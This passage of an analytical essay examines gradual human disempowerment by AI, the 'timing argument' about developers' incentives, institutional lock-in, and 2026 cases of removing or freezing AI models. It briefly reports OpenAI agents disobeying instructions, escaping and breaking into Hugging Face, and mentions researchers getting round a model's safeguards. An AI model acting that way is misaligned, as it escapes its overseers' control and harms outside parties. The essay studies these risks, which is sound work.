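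Altman has also faced physical danger. On 10 April a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his San Francisco home. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old suspect at OpenAI's headquarters less than two hours later. The suspect had a manifesto that threatened AI chief executives, board members and investors and warned that AI would wipe out humanity, according to Metro Weekly's *Sam Altman’s Home Firebombed, Then Shot At Days Later* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, and in July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Two days after the firebombing, somebody appeared to fire a shot from a car outside the same house, but police have not publicly connected that incident to AI.

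Altman published a photograph of his family, hoping to discourage another attacker. He said that fear about AI was justified, defended his work and asked for calmer rhetoric. Campaigners for slower AI development, including PauseAI, condemned the violence, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*.

Many peaceful people dislike the industry too. The News International's *Man arrested for allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house* cites NBC News polling from the spring in which AI was less popular than US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Hostility to data centres arguably helped the Democrats win the midterm elections in November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports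 that when Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised not to "bend to either business or political pressure" while protesters stood outside. The promise might make Anthropic harder for investors to corrupt, but it could also make the company less responsive to the public.

### Do these losses undermine the timing argument?

The timing argument is that developers' self-interest cannot prompt action in time, because their losses come after the point of no return. Developers already suffered some harm in 2026, which rules out the crude version of this argument, that nothing bad happens to them until the end. The events of that year also show that a company will slow down somewhat after a sufficiently alarming incident.

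Most of the losses that reached OpenAI in 2026 came from AI that disobeys or harms its users, but gradual disempowerment can happen with AI that does neither. If OpenAI's agents had followed their instructions all summer, they would not have broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had no incident to pause training over, and California would have been without the main part of its case. Businesses would have kept handing work to AI, perhaps faster, because the agents would have seemed more trustworthy.

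OpenAI's repairs fit this pattern. The company is isolating its test systems, monitoring more of its agents and training them to stop when a task is impossible. These steps are sensible, but they are meant to make agents safer to use, and safer agents will probably be given more work. OpenAI also wants its monitoring to eventually shut down dangerous activity without human involvement, because agents act faster than people can. Delegating that decision is narrow and probably wise, but it still means responding to a loss of control over AI partly by handing another decision to machines.

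Someone defending the shared-fate argument has two good replies. First, a pause in training delays both the models that would replace people and those that might escape, so a pause prompted by fear of sudden disasters could also give people more time to prevent slow ones. Second, visible incidents may result from gradual delegation to AI. OpenAI's staff missed the message board partly because they could not follow everything their agents were doing, and a company that fixed this would understand its own operations better.

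Both replies have some merit, but they rely on luck. Visible incidents must keep happening and must come from the same systems that are quietly taking over human decisions. The July incident is discouraging because OpenAI's staff saw part of its slow phase without recognising what it meant, and the company changed course after the sudden phase that followed.

Public hostility is better evidence against the timing argument, because ordinary growth in AI can cause it without any accident. But it may affect AI companies mainly through elections. If voters force the companies to slow down, they will be using power they still have, and developers' self-interest will have played little part.

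### A founder who grows richer while AI makes the decisions

Suppose a founder owns 3% of an AI company, and an AI system recommends whom to hire, what to build and how to answer regulators. In 2027 her stake is worth $20 billion, and she rejects 30% of the system's recommendations. By 2031 her stake is worth $60 billion, and she rejects 1%. Has she suffered a serious personal loss?

Whether she has lost control depends on what would happen if she said no more often. The falling rate alone can't show this, as with the doctors who rarely override a diagnostic system. Perhaps the company would still obey her, in which case she has delegated her decisions without losing control of them, as an owner might leave the accounts to an excellent accountant. But perhaps her managers would appeal to the board, the board would ask the same AI system for advice, and she would be unable to explain why her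 plan was better. In that case she has already lost most of her control, though nothing has happened yet to make her notice.

The second possibility is harder to detect because she gets richer every year, which looks like evidence that the arrangement serves her. She might not discover the problem until she tries to slow the company down for safety, which the shared-fate argument relies on her being able to do.

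Anthropic's founders are not in this position yet, as far as outsiders can tell. Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, two months before the listing gave each founder a fortune of more than $20 billion. But writing code is different from deciding what a company should do, and the founders still hold a majority of the shareholder votes. That majority would protect them less if all seven began asking Claude how to vote.

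The founder with the $60 billion stake could test her control while little depends on the result. She could cancel a minor project that the AI system favours, refuse to give a reason, and see whether it stays cancelled.

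## The timing argument, premise by premise

A founder who cancels a minor project to see whether it stays cancelled might learn that she has lost control while she can still do something about it. The timing argument is that developers will mostly learn this too late. In full, it goes:

1. There is a point of no return, a last date on which developers, with the means they have, could start to reclaim human control with a reasonable chance of success.
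2. Gradual disempowerment causes developers no serious personal loss until after that date, if it ever does.
3. Until they feel such a loss, self-interest will not move developers to intervene, either because they don't look ahead or because the losses they foresee weigh too little against what they would have to give up.

Therefore, developers' self-interest will not make them intervene against gradual disempowerment in time.

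The conclusion follows from the premises. Up to the point of no return, developers have not yet felt a serious loss (premise 2), so self-interest isn't moving them to intervene (premise 3). If they start after that point, they will probably fail (premise 1).

The premises concern losses from gradual disempowerment only, so OpenAI's pause in training after its agents escaped is not a counterexample.

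### Where each premise could fail

Premise 1 is false if people could recover control no matter how late they started. For that, recovery would have to stay fairly quick and easy. But *The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a mathematical model of skill loss in which a society that delegates for a decade needs centuries to recover.

Premise 2 is false if the process hurts developers early. For now, many founders are strengthening their position through share structures that let them keep voting control with a minority of the equity, as Whitehead describes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*.

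Premise 3 is the easiest to misread, because it can hold even if developers foresee the harm. Suppose a founder believes there is a 40% chance that gradual disempowerment will eventually cost her $20 billion, an expected loss of $8 billion. Slowing her company down would cost her $3 billion, which would be worth it if that removed the danger. But if her rivals carry on, slowing down might cut the chance only from 40% to 35%, which is worth $1 billion to her. She would then have no selfish reason to slow down, even though she foresees the loss.

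The argument also depends on premise 3 more than its place at the end suggests. Losing late isn't enough to stop people from protecting themselves, since plenty of people who have never been in a car crash wear seat belts. The first two premises would hold for a sudden extinction as well, and developers could still be expected to try to avoid that. Gradual disempowerment is different because a developer may reasonably doubt that it would ever reach the owners of AI companies.

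Developers do look ahead. In September 2026 Amodei urged the industry to "pace the frontier" so that safety research could keep up, and Altman and Musk backed greater caution, according to The Indian Express' *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*. But developers can foresee a danger to the public without expecting to lose anything themselves. OpenAI has a team founded on the idea that concentration of power is the largest long-run risk, as Dean explains in *These Parchment Barriers*. The team fears that states with automated armies and tax revenue from data centres would no longer need to bargain with their people. An owner of OpenAI could agree with all of this and still expect to have a say in how things are run.

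### Who else could act

Even if all three premises are true, gradual disempowerment might not happen, and developers might help prevent it. The argument rules out only one motive for developers to act, the fear of losing out themselves. They might still act from conscience, and other people might act against the developers' wishes.

Some employees of AI developers have already raised concerns publicly. The researcher Jacob Coxon worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, then resigned and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Other Anthropic researchers publicly echoed parts of his concern, according to Sharma and Monalisa in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*. They add that conscience may not be enough, since a company can recognise the danger and still conclude that it can't slow down because a competitor won't.

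Amodei has gone further than asking for caution. He told CBS that some kind of joint governance of AI by democratically elected governments might be the right direction, though he did not agree to hand over his company. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which recounts the interview, objects that a democratic process would start with whether to build such AI at all, and that Amodei has already made that decision for everyone. The objection has force, but it concerns his right to decide. If he accepted binding oversight while it could still work, he would help prevent disempowerment before losing anything himself.

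Governments can act without being asked. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) argues that if a company tried to seize control, its own government would probably notice its growing power and could intervene. But governments don't always use the powers they have. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the commitment lets each company's board oversee the company's audits and gives no regulator the power to demand reports or punish breaches.

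The public might resist as well. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens disempowerment but, in his view, leaving out feedback that would hinder it. He says they therefore imagine a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He compares the effect of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, workers who expect AI to make them powerless might organise against it while they still have jobs and can strike. Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", a break in social life that people bring about because they expect a technological one.

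Jedlička's point is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would go smoothly, though it doesn't show that the opposition would win. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace whoever resists delegating to AI, and a country whose workers block automation might fall behind one whose workers can't. But Jedlička's argument doesn't require the public to win everywhere. It leaves the timing argument intact but makes its conclusion less alarming, because the public could act on a loss it foresaw even if developers did not.

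Each group that might step in would lose the power to do so at a different point. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says that strikes and uprisings won't be effective once machines do all the economic and military work. Elections might last longer but achieve less. In an interview with Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought described a future United States in which political parties use biased AI from large technology companies to help choose their candidates. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the most generous handouts wins, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and although everyone can still vote, they can no longer take back control by voting.

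### Developers who never lose and developers who lose late

Premise 2 covers two futures. In the strong version of the timing argument, developers never suffer a serious loss, because a small elite keeps control while everyone else loses it. In the weak version, developers suffer a serious loss, but only after the point of no return.

Davidson's view of who would keep power supports the strong version. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he finds it hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies could be disempowered unless AI is misaligned. Cotra (2026) likewise warns in *Could a company overpower nations?* that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power.

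David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, describes something closer to the weak version. He told 80,000 Hours that owners might end up like the kings who became figureheads, nominally in charge of a machine economy they don't understand. Before that, there could be a long and pleasant period in which goods and services become very cheap and people enjoy their luxury apartments. The frightening phase would come after the economy had doubled so many times that something basic, perhaps land or energy, ran short and people had to compete with machines for it. Duvenaud adds that people might lose the competition for political power sooner than that. If so, owners would still be comfortable after they lost their influence, and they might wait for a material loss that came much too late to be a useful warning.

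He admits that he has no decisive account of how owners would lose even a small income from the machines, so the weak version is far from certain. But the shared-fate argument still fails if he is wrong, because owners who keep their power and income have even less selfish reason to intervene. An optimist who insists that AI executives will be fine is arguing for the strong version instead of the weak one.

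Better forecasting would help only in the weak version. A founder who correctly foresees in 2030 that she will be a figurehead by 2045 has some selfish reason to act, though perhaps not enough. If she correctly foresees that she will still be in charge in 2045, the forecast gives her no such reason and may well make her more relaxed.

Developers also may not all share the same future. Hadshar notes that people at AI companies outside the lead would be among the losers if a tiny group took control. The leading company's owners might not belong to that group either. Nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that AI far surpasses people this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. Routes that involve only a company leader account for about 8 of those percentage points, and most of the risk involves a head of government. These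 are largely gut estimates, but they give developers a reason to doubt that concentrated power would protect them.

Duvenaud thinks the outcome may depend on whether people learn to coordinate before they lose the influence to make use of it, and he doesn't know whether they will. People now have a lot of influence but coordinate badly, and AI should make coordination easier while human influence declines. In the weak version, easier coordination could weaken premise 3, because the founder who would gain only $1 billion by slowing down alone might gain much more if her rivals slowed down too.

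### An illustration with two dates

Some invented numbers show how the point of no return and developers' losses interact. Let *h*(*t*) be the share of essential work, such as running hospitals and power grids, that people could do without AI after *t* years:

*h*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp((*t* − 10)/2))

People can do about 99% of this work at the start and 92% in year 5. The share then drops to 50% in year 10 and 8% in year 15.

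Suppose that taking back control requires three years, and that people must still be able to do at least 40% of essential work without AI when they finish. The share falls to 40% when exp((*t* − 10)/2) = 1.5, so *t* = 10 + 2 ln 1.5, or about year 10.8. They must therefore start by about year 7.8. At that point they can still do 75% of essential work without AI, and most of them would probably not believe that they were about to run out of time.

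Suppose developers' influence follows the same curve *d* years later. If they respond only after losing half of it, they respond in year 10 + *d*. To respond before the deadline of year 7.8, *d* must be below −2.2, so developers must lose their influence more than two years before everyone else. If a 10% loss is enough, they respond in about year 5.6 + *d*, so they can lag behind everyone else by up to 2.2 years and still be in time.

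The table gives the longest lag, in years, that still leaves developers time to stop gradual disempowerment. A negative number means they have to lose influence before everyone else.

| Time needed for recovery | Last starting date | Developers respond to a 10% loss | To a 25% loss | To a 50% loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 year | Year 9.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| 3 years | Year 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
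| 5 years | Year 5.8 | 0.2 | −2.0 | −4.2 |

More generally, if developers respond to losing a share *x* of their influence, their lag and the recovery time together can't exceed 0.8 + 2 ln((1 − *x*)/*x*) years. This limit is 5.2 years for a 10% loss and 0.8 years for a 50% loss. Any time developers spend noticing the loss and arguing about what to do also counts toward the limit.

So the same curve can support either side of the dispute. If developers become alarmed quickly and society can recover quickly, they could lose influence well after the public does and still act in time. Developers who ignore everything short of a disaster would be too late even if they lost influence at the same time as everyone else.

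A 10% threshold is probably optimistic for a loss of influence. Influence is harder to measure than money, so a founder might lose much more than 10% of hers before she noticed.

The curve can also test Davidson's claim that slowness gives people time to respond. Spread the decline over twice as long, by dividing by 4 instead of 2, and keep recovery at three years. Developers who respond to a 10% loss can now lag by 7.4 years instead of 2.2. Those who wait for a 50% loss still have to lose influence 1.4 years before everyone else. Slowness therefore helps a great deal if small losses alarm developers, and not much otherwise. (It may also make small losses harder to notice, which the formula ignores.)

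The lag could be negative if, as *A model of the final phase* describes, the leading AI systems gradually take over management and decision-making inside the companies that own them. Developers might then lose influence before most voters or officials do, perhaps early enough to alarm them. But they would have lost influence over the company they needed to stop. The illustration measures only whether society could still run itself without AI. A founder who notices in year 7 that she has lost half her authority may find that society still has time but her own staff no longer take orders from her.

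## How reliance on AI in firms and states becomes hard to undo

Premise 1 of the timing argument concerns whole institutions, such as banks, ministries and armies, rather than a single company whose staff no longer obey its founder. The premise fails if these institutions could always give up AI about as easily as they adopted it.

### Path dependence, lock-in and ratchets

Earlier choices can narrow later ones, even for people who had no part in them. This is called path dependence, and railways are an example. Parliament settled a long fight between rival British track widths, or gauges, with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, more than twenty incompatible gauges eventually gave way to one, largely because the Union won the Civil War, as Jedlička recounts. An engineer who later preferred wider track could not realistically build it.

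Path dependence can be harmless, as with railway gauge, which few passengers care about. It becomes lock-in when changing course is very difficult or impossible. A ratchet is a process that moves easily in one direction but is hard to reverse. For example, a company can close its human call centre in a month but might need two years to hire and train a new one.

Lock-in can happen without a ratchet. A country that chooses once which side of the road to drive on is locked in from then on. A ratchet can also turn for years before it locks anyone in. A firm that automates 2% of its remaining jobs every year and never rehires has about 82% of its staff left after a decade, and could still reverse the policy.

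Jedlička notes that lock-in often has little to do with one technology being better. People stay with a technology because everyone else uses it, they have already paid for it, or their routines depend on it. Such lock-in can end quickly if people agree to switch together. In 1886, railways across the American South moved their rails to almost the standard gauge in about two days. They had fixed a date in advance and had plenty of workers who knew how to move a rail. Institutions that wanted to give up AI would also need an agreement and people who can do the work, and gradual disempowerment could deprive them of both.

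### Why firms keep going

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to face the same choice as the hammer factory, which is to automate or close. Suppose a careful insurer has an employee approve every claim, while a rival lets an AI system pay claims immediately and charges customers less. If the careful insurer replaces its claims assessors with AI too and later regrets it, it will have to rebuild the department while charging more than its competitors.

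How quickly reliance on AI spreads depends on how large an advantage it gives. Say automated insurers start with 10% of the market and grow 10% a year faster than the others. The ratio of their share to everyone else's starts at 1 to 9 and is multiplied by 1.1 each year, so they reach half the market after about 23 years (1.1²³ ≈ 9). With a 30% advantage, it takes about 8 years. Managers who copy a successful competitor before losing customers would shorten both periods.

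Oversight doesn't always put a firm at a disadvantage. An automated insurer whose AI system wrongly rejects 50,000 claims could be sued and lose much of its reputation, and a more careful insurer would gain its customers. Competition pushes firms to drop oversight, and keeps them from restoring it, only where oversight costs them more than the mistakes it prevents. This is probably true of fewer industries today than Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies, but the number should grow as AI systems make fewer mistakes. Firms also have no commercial reason to count the loss of human influence as a mistake.

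Some of AI's advantage over human workers comes from the law. Kulveit and colleagues point out that employing people involves minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while AI systems face few equivalent costs. A firm may therefore save money by replacing a worker with an AI system that does the job no better. Governments could reduce this advantage by changing those rules.

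But when firms rely on AI to keep up with competitors, one government can limit that reliance only among firms that compete under its laws. A Financial Times column in The Irish Times compares AI with medicines, which companies must test before selling, and argues that tests for AI would have to apply globally because the competition is global. A country that requires human approval of every insurance claim could protect its assessors' jobs, unless its citizens can buy cheaper insurance from abroad.

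People's expectations can also turn the ratchet before AI is any good at the job. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. A student choosing a career in 2027 might not be a qualified radiologist until 2040. If she expects AI to read scans by then, she will choose something else, and hospitals that expect the same will pay for fewer training posts. By 2040 there are too few radiologists even if the AI turned out worse than everyone hoped, and the hospitals buy it because they have nobody else. (How hard lost skills are to regain is a separate matter.)

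Expectations don't always have this effect. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but they kept doing so. One expert's forecast was evidently not enough to stop the training, though it might stop if students, hospitals and the people who fund both shared such a forecast.

Long contracts also make it more expensive to return to human staff, even if the AI hasn't improved. Suppose a bank signs an eight-year contract for AI at $50 million a year to replace staff who cost $80 million a year, and after three years it wants the staff back. Without the contract, going back would cost an extra $30 million a year, or $150 million over the remaining five years. With the contract, the bank must pay for the AI whether it uses it or not, so going back would cost an extra $400 million, the full wages for those five years.

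The developer that sells the AI may also be bound by contracts. If it has promised to pay for data centres for the next ten years, it needs customers to keep buying, and it has a strong reason to lobby against any law that would let them stop. Contracts expire, so by themselves they only delay a reversal, but the delay is serious if the bank's assessors or a country's engineers will have retired by the time it ends.

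### Governments that need their people less

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Kulveit has compared AI-run states with oil states. He and his colleagues argue that citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and that a government with its own income can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. In South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, autocratic governments invested in education because they needed a productive population, and Kulveit and colleagues think this was a substantial cause of the move to democracy two generations later.

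AI could change a government's priorities by weakening its financial reason to invest in its people, even if the government became no crueler. For example, suppose a government takes $80 billion of its $100 billion revenue from workers, and spending $10 billion on schools eventually raises $12 billion in extra tax. Even a finance minister with no interest in children would build the schools. If workers came to supply only $10 billion of the revenue and AI companies supplied the rest, the same schools might bring in $1.5 billion. The minister would then need another reason to build them, such as kindness or fear of the voters.

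This change is far from complete in the United States, where pay for human work has stayed at around 60% of national income for more than a century. The comparison with oil states is also weaker for established democracies. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remains one. Oil money could have let its government ignore its people, but voters could remove it. But Norway, like every other oil state, still needed people for its police and army.

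Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that relies on human police and soldiers cannot badly mistreat the communities they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse orders, as in August 1991, when a coup in Moscow collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Automated forces would have no relatives among the protesters, and AI surveillance might let a government break up a protest before it started.

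If that happened, premise 1 would probably be true for ordinary citizens, regardless of what it cost to retrain radiologists. High costs can delay a reversal, but people may pay them if they want it badly enough. Citizens who could neither revolt nor refuse to cooperate would have no way to force a reversal on a government that would not listen, however much they wanted one.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a small example of a state replacing an AI supplier that refused its demands. Anthropic would not let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes" and moved its work to other companies (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Those companies may not agree to everything Anthropic refused. But a supplier that can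 be replaced has far less power to refuse than an army has when nobody else can fight.

### Remedies that move the problem elsewhere

If AI takes people's wages, a government could tax AI companies and send everyone a monthly payment. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this shifts the burden of protecting people onto the state. People who used to fund the government would now depend on it, so they would lose economic leverage over the government while it gained leverage over them. If it later stopped serving them, they would have no wages to fall back on and no taxes to withhold. The same problem arises if a government protects people from manipulative AI content, because it then needs the power to decide what they may see.

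People can depend on a government and still have power over it. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on state payments, yet politicians are afraid to anger them because they vote. Their dependence would be dangerous mainly if votes stopped mattering. A remedy that moves the burden onto the state is reasonable while elections work, provided it doesn't become an excuse to neglect them.

AI could also make institutions last longer. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve an institution's aims in great detail and pursue them competently for millions of years or more. Human institutions change partly because leaders die, successors disagree with them, and officials forget or reinterpret the original purpose. An AI system could keep exact copies of its instructions, compare them, and restore any copy that had changed.

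Suppose a country appoints an AI constitutional court in 2040 and trains it on the views of that year's judges. A human court would have new members by 2070, but the AI court could still rule as the 2040 judges would have. This would be lock-in only if no one outside the court could replace it. Legislators could make the court's perfect memory a harmless convenience by requiring a fresh vote on the court every ten years, but they would have to make that rule while they still controlled the court.

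### Would society let this happen?

In his August 2026 critique, Jedlička calls gradual scenarios technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat technology as the main force in history and people as onlookers. His complaint that they leave out resistance is part of this broader objection. Borrowing an image from a historian of warfare, he argues that an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it and may fight over the decision.

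He expects such fights over AI. Workers at AI companies and in the businesses that serve them might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", while people who have lost work or independence might form a movement against them. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. Whom the public blames for a layoff may matter more than whether AI caused it.

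Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, China's government tightly controls companies, and the United States has left its AI industry comparatively free. A country that automated slowly could keep people who know how to run a hospital or a tax office without AI, and other countries could learn from them. This is perhaps the most useful point in the critique, because it suggests that skills and institutions might survive somewhere after most places have lost them.

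The critique overstates what Kulveit and colleagues leave out. They consider whether governments, markets and culture could keep one another in check, and argue that the links between them can also spread the damage. But they say much less about strikes, political movements and open conflict. They mostly assume that automated security forces would contain a revolt, and don't explain why people would wait to revolt until those forces were ready.

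Jedlička's examples are less encouraging than his argument. He concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. His AI-loyalists would be a powerful group with a financial interest in more AI, so they would also make reliance on it harder to undo. A failed uprising could strengthen the people it was meant to remove. He accepts that gradual disempowerment might continue for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that humanity could lose control permanently.

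The critique therefore makes the deadline in premise 1 harder to predict but doesn't remove it, because a successful movement could delay it by decades and a crushed one could bring it forward. The outcome would depend partly on how hard it is for an institution to stop using AI once it has started, and there is already some evidence about that.

### Four attempts to take AI away

| What people lost | Who decided | How fast | What they could use instead | Did it last? |
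|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025 | OpenAI | At once | GPT-5 | No, it came back within days |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The president and the defence secretary | About seven months | AI from other companies | Yes, so far |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | The US Commerce Department | Within hours | Older Claude models and AI from other companies | No, the order ended after 18 days |
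| AI for students in New York City and Los Angeles, 2026 | The school districts | Announced in September | Schoolwork without AI | Too early to know |

OpenAI had complete technical control over GPT-4o, yet it reversed its withdrawal of the model when users objected. The reprieve lasted only about six months, and OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The company had withdrawn it only to simplify its products, and might have refused to restore it if it had thought the model was dangerous. Even so, a developer that wants to withdraw a popular AI system for everyone's good should expect resistance from its own customers, many of whom will be able to switch to competitors.

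#### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon's experience is the best evidence about large institutions, because Claude had been part of classified work for some time. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The next day, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the US military kept using Claude during the war.

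Many of the staff didn't want to give up Claude. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes employees who deliberately delayed the change, and one federal agency's chief information officer who planned to stall in the hope that the Pentagon and Anthropic would settle. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. A contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The software company Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, because it had built them with Anthropic's coding tool.

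An internal Pentagon memo also allowed exemptions for critical work "where no viable alternative exists", according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump’s Pentagon*. The memo prioritised removing Claude from systems connected with nuclear weapons and missile defence. A lawyer for government contractors said most suppliers would struggle to certify that their supply chains contained nothing from Anthropic.

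Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude by 10 September and that Maven had switched months earlier. But people familiar with the matter said the military was still using Claude for intelligence and for operations against Iran in late September, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The department announced on 5 October, 39 days after the six months ran out, that it had stopped using Claude. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said that "these things are not just plug and play".

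A government that is determined to remove an AI system from its own offices can evidently do so, which is some reason for optimism. The Pentagon took about seven months, during wartime, to remove a tool that its staff liked, when at least one contractor had expected certification alone to take a year or more. Orders from the top worked because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

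The order was less effective outside the Pentagon. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's wider directive, and the agency that runs government purchasing put Anthropic back on its lists. But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's own ban two to one, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic's business hardly suffered. Its annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, and the day after the order Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States. The Congressional Research Service thinks the dispute contributed to the app's popularity, so an attempt to reduce AI use in one place may have increased it elsewhere.

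Most importantly, the Pentagon never tried to stop relying on AI when it replaced one company's models with those of several others. Michael said the mistake had been to depend on a single model, and his remedy was to use several. This makes the military less dependent on any one developer, but no less dependent on AI. One official told Vincent that staff must run work through AI at least once before bringing it into the office.

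#### Freezing Anthropic's newest models

The Commerce Department's freeze showed how quickly a government can act when it doesn't have to replace anything. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received an order to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

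The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, which are meant to stop people using it to attack computer systems. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding but obeyed it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. The company trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, promised the government earlier access to future models, and got permission to restore Fable 5 on 30 June.

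Turning the models off was easy partly because they were so new. No hospital had spent three years rebuilding its operations around Fable 5, and all of Anthropic's older models kept working. The same order applied to every advanced AI system in 2035 might also take effect in an afternoon, but hospitals that relied on those systems would need replacements the same day. The time it takes to shut AI systems down is therefore a poor guide to the recovery time, which determines the point of no return.

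The freeze was brief, but it changed how companies release models. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Short interventions can therefore give a government more power over AI companies, at least for a while. Critics objected to how the government imposed the freeze. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepted that governments must sometimes block advanced AI, but said in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models* that this decision did not follow a clear, rules-based process.

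Using this power may also weaken it. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) warns that countries and companies respond to export controls by looking for alternatives, and the Congressional Research Service reports that the freeze renewed other countries' efforts to rely less on American technology. If they succeed, a future American freeze would affect fewer of the world's AI systems. But no single government could then cut everyone off, which would give some protection against concentrated power.

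#### School bans, and how far small cases go

The school bans come closest to a return to human work, because a student who loses access to AI has to write the essay. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. It helped that teachers in both cities had taught without AI a few years earlier, and that no school would lose business to a faster competitor. But the districts cannot easily control what students do at home, and the bans are only a few months old.

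For premise 1, these cases show that institutions can still withdraw AI. They also suggest that users resist losing an AI system even when they can switch to another, and that an institution may need months to replace a system it had used for only a couple of years. According to Scientific American, staff had to remove Claude from each of the Pentagon's systems piece by piece, and any replacement had to pass strict security reviews. Removing AI would be a much larger task in a society that had used it in every ministry for decades.

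Different offices could work in parallel, and an emergency might persuade people to accept worse services for a while, so the seven months can't simply be multiplied by the number of ministries. The bigger difference is that in 2026 each institution could rely on others that were working normally. The Pentagon could buy from OpenAI and xAI, appeal judges could hear the case, and Congress could have changed the law. If every AI system had to be removed at once, there would be no other supplier to switch to, and the courts and legislators might be trying to stop using the same systems.

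Giving up AI would also mean much more work for people. One defence official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes on Claude at home what took him four hours on government computers. His estimate can't be typical of every job, but without AI an office of people like him would need many more staff or have to do much less. The Pentagon's staff at least still knew how to use Excel when they went back to it in March 2026.

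## Skill loss as a one-way process: two mathematical models

The Pentagon's staff could return to Excel because they had learned it before AI arrived. Officials who start their careers in 2035 may never have worked without AI, and many older ones will be out of practice. This kind of loss can reinforce itself, because people who get worse at a task have more reason to hand it to AI, which leaves them with less practice.

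### How skill and delegation affect each other

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who has many similar tasks, does some alone and gives the rest to an AI system. The person's skill, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work. Delegation, *p*, is the share of tasks given to the AI system, whose skill, *a*, stays fixed. Work of skill *s* has an expected loss of (1 − *s*)², so the expected loss is 0.36 for a person with skill 0.4 and 0.25 for an AI system with skill 0.5.

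Skill changes at the rate

d*s*/d*t* = *s*(1 − *s*)[(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ*ps*]

The term (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) represents learning, which is fast when people do most tasks themselves and still have a lot to learn. The term Δ*ps* represents forgetting, which is fast when they delegate a lot and have a lot of skill to lose. Δ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) slows all change as skill nears 0 or 1, which keeps it between those values.

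Delegation changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = κ*p*(1 − *p*)[(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

The term in square brackets is the person's expected loss when working alone minus the AI system's expected loss. People delegate more when the AI system does better work than they do, and less when it does worse. κ sets how quickly they adjust.

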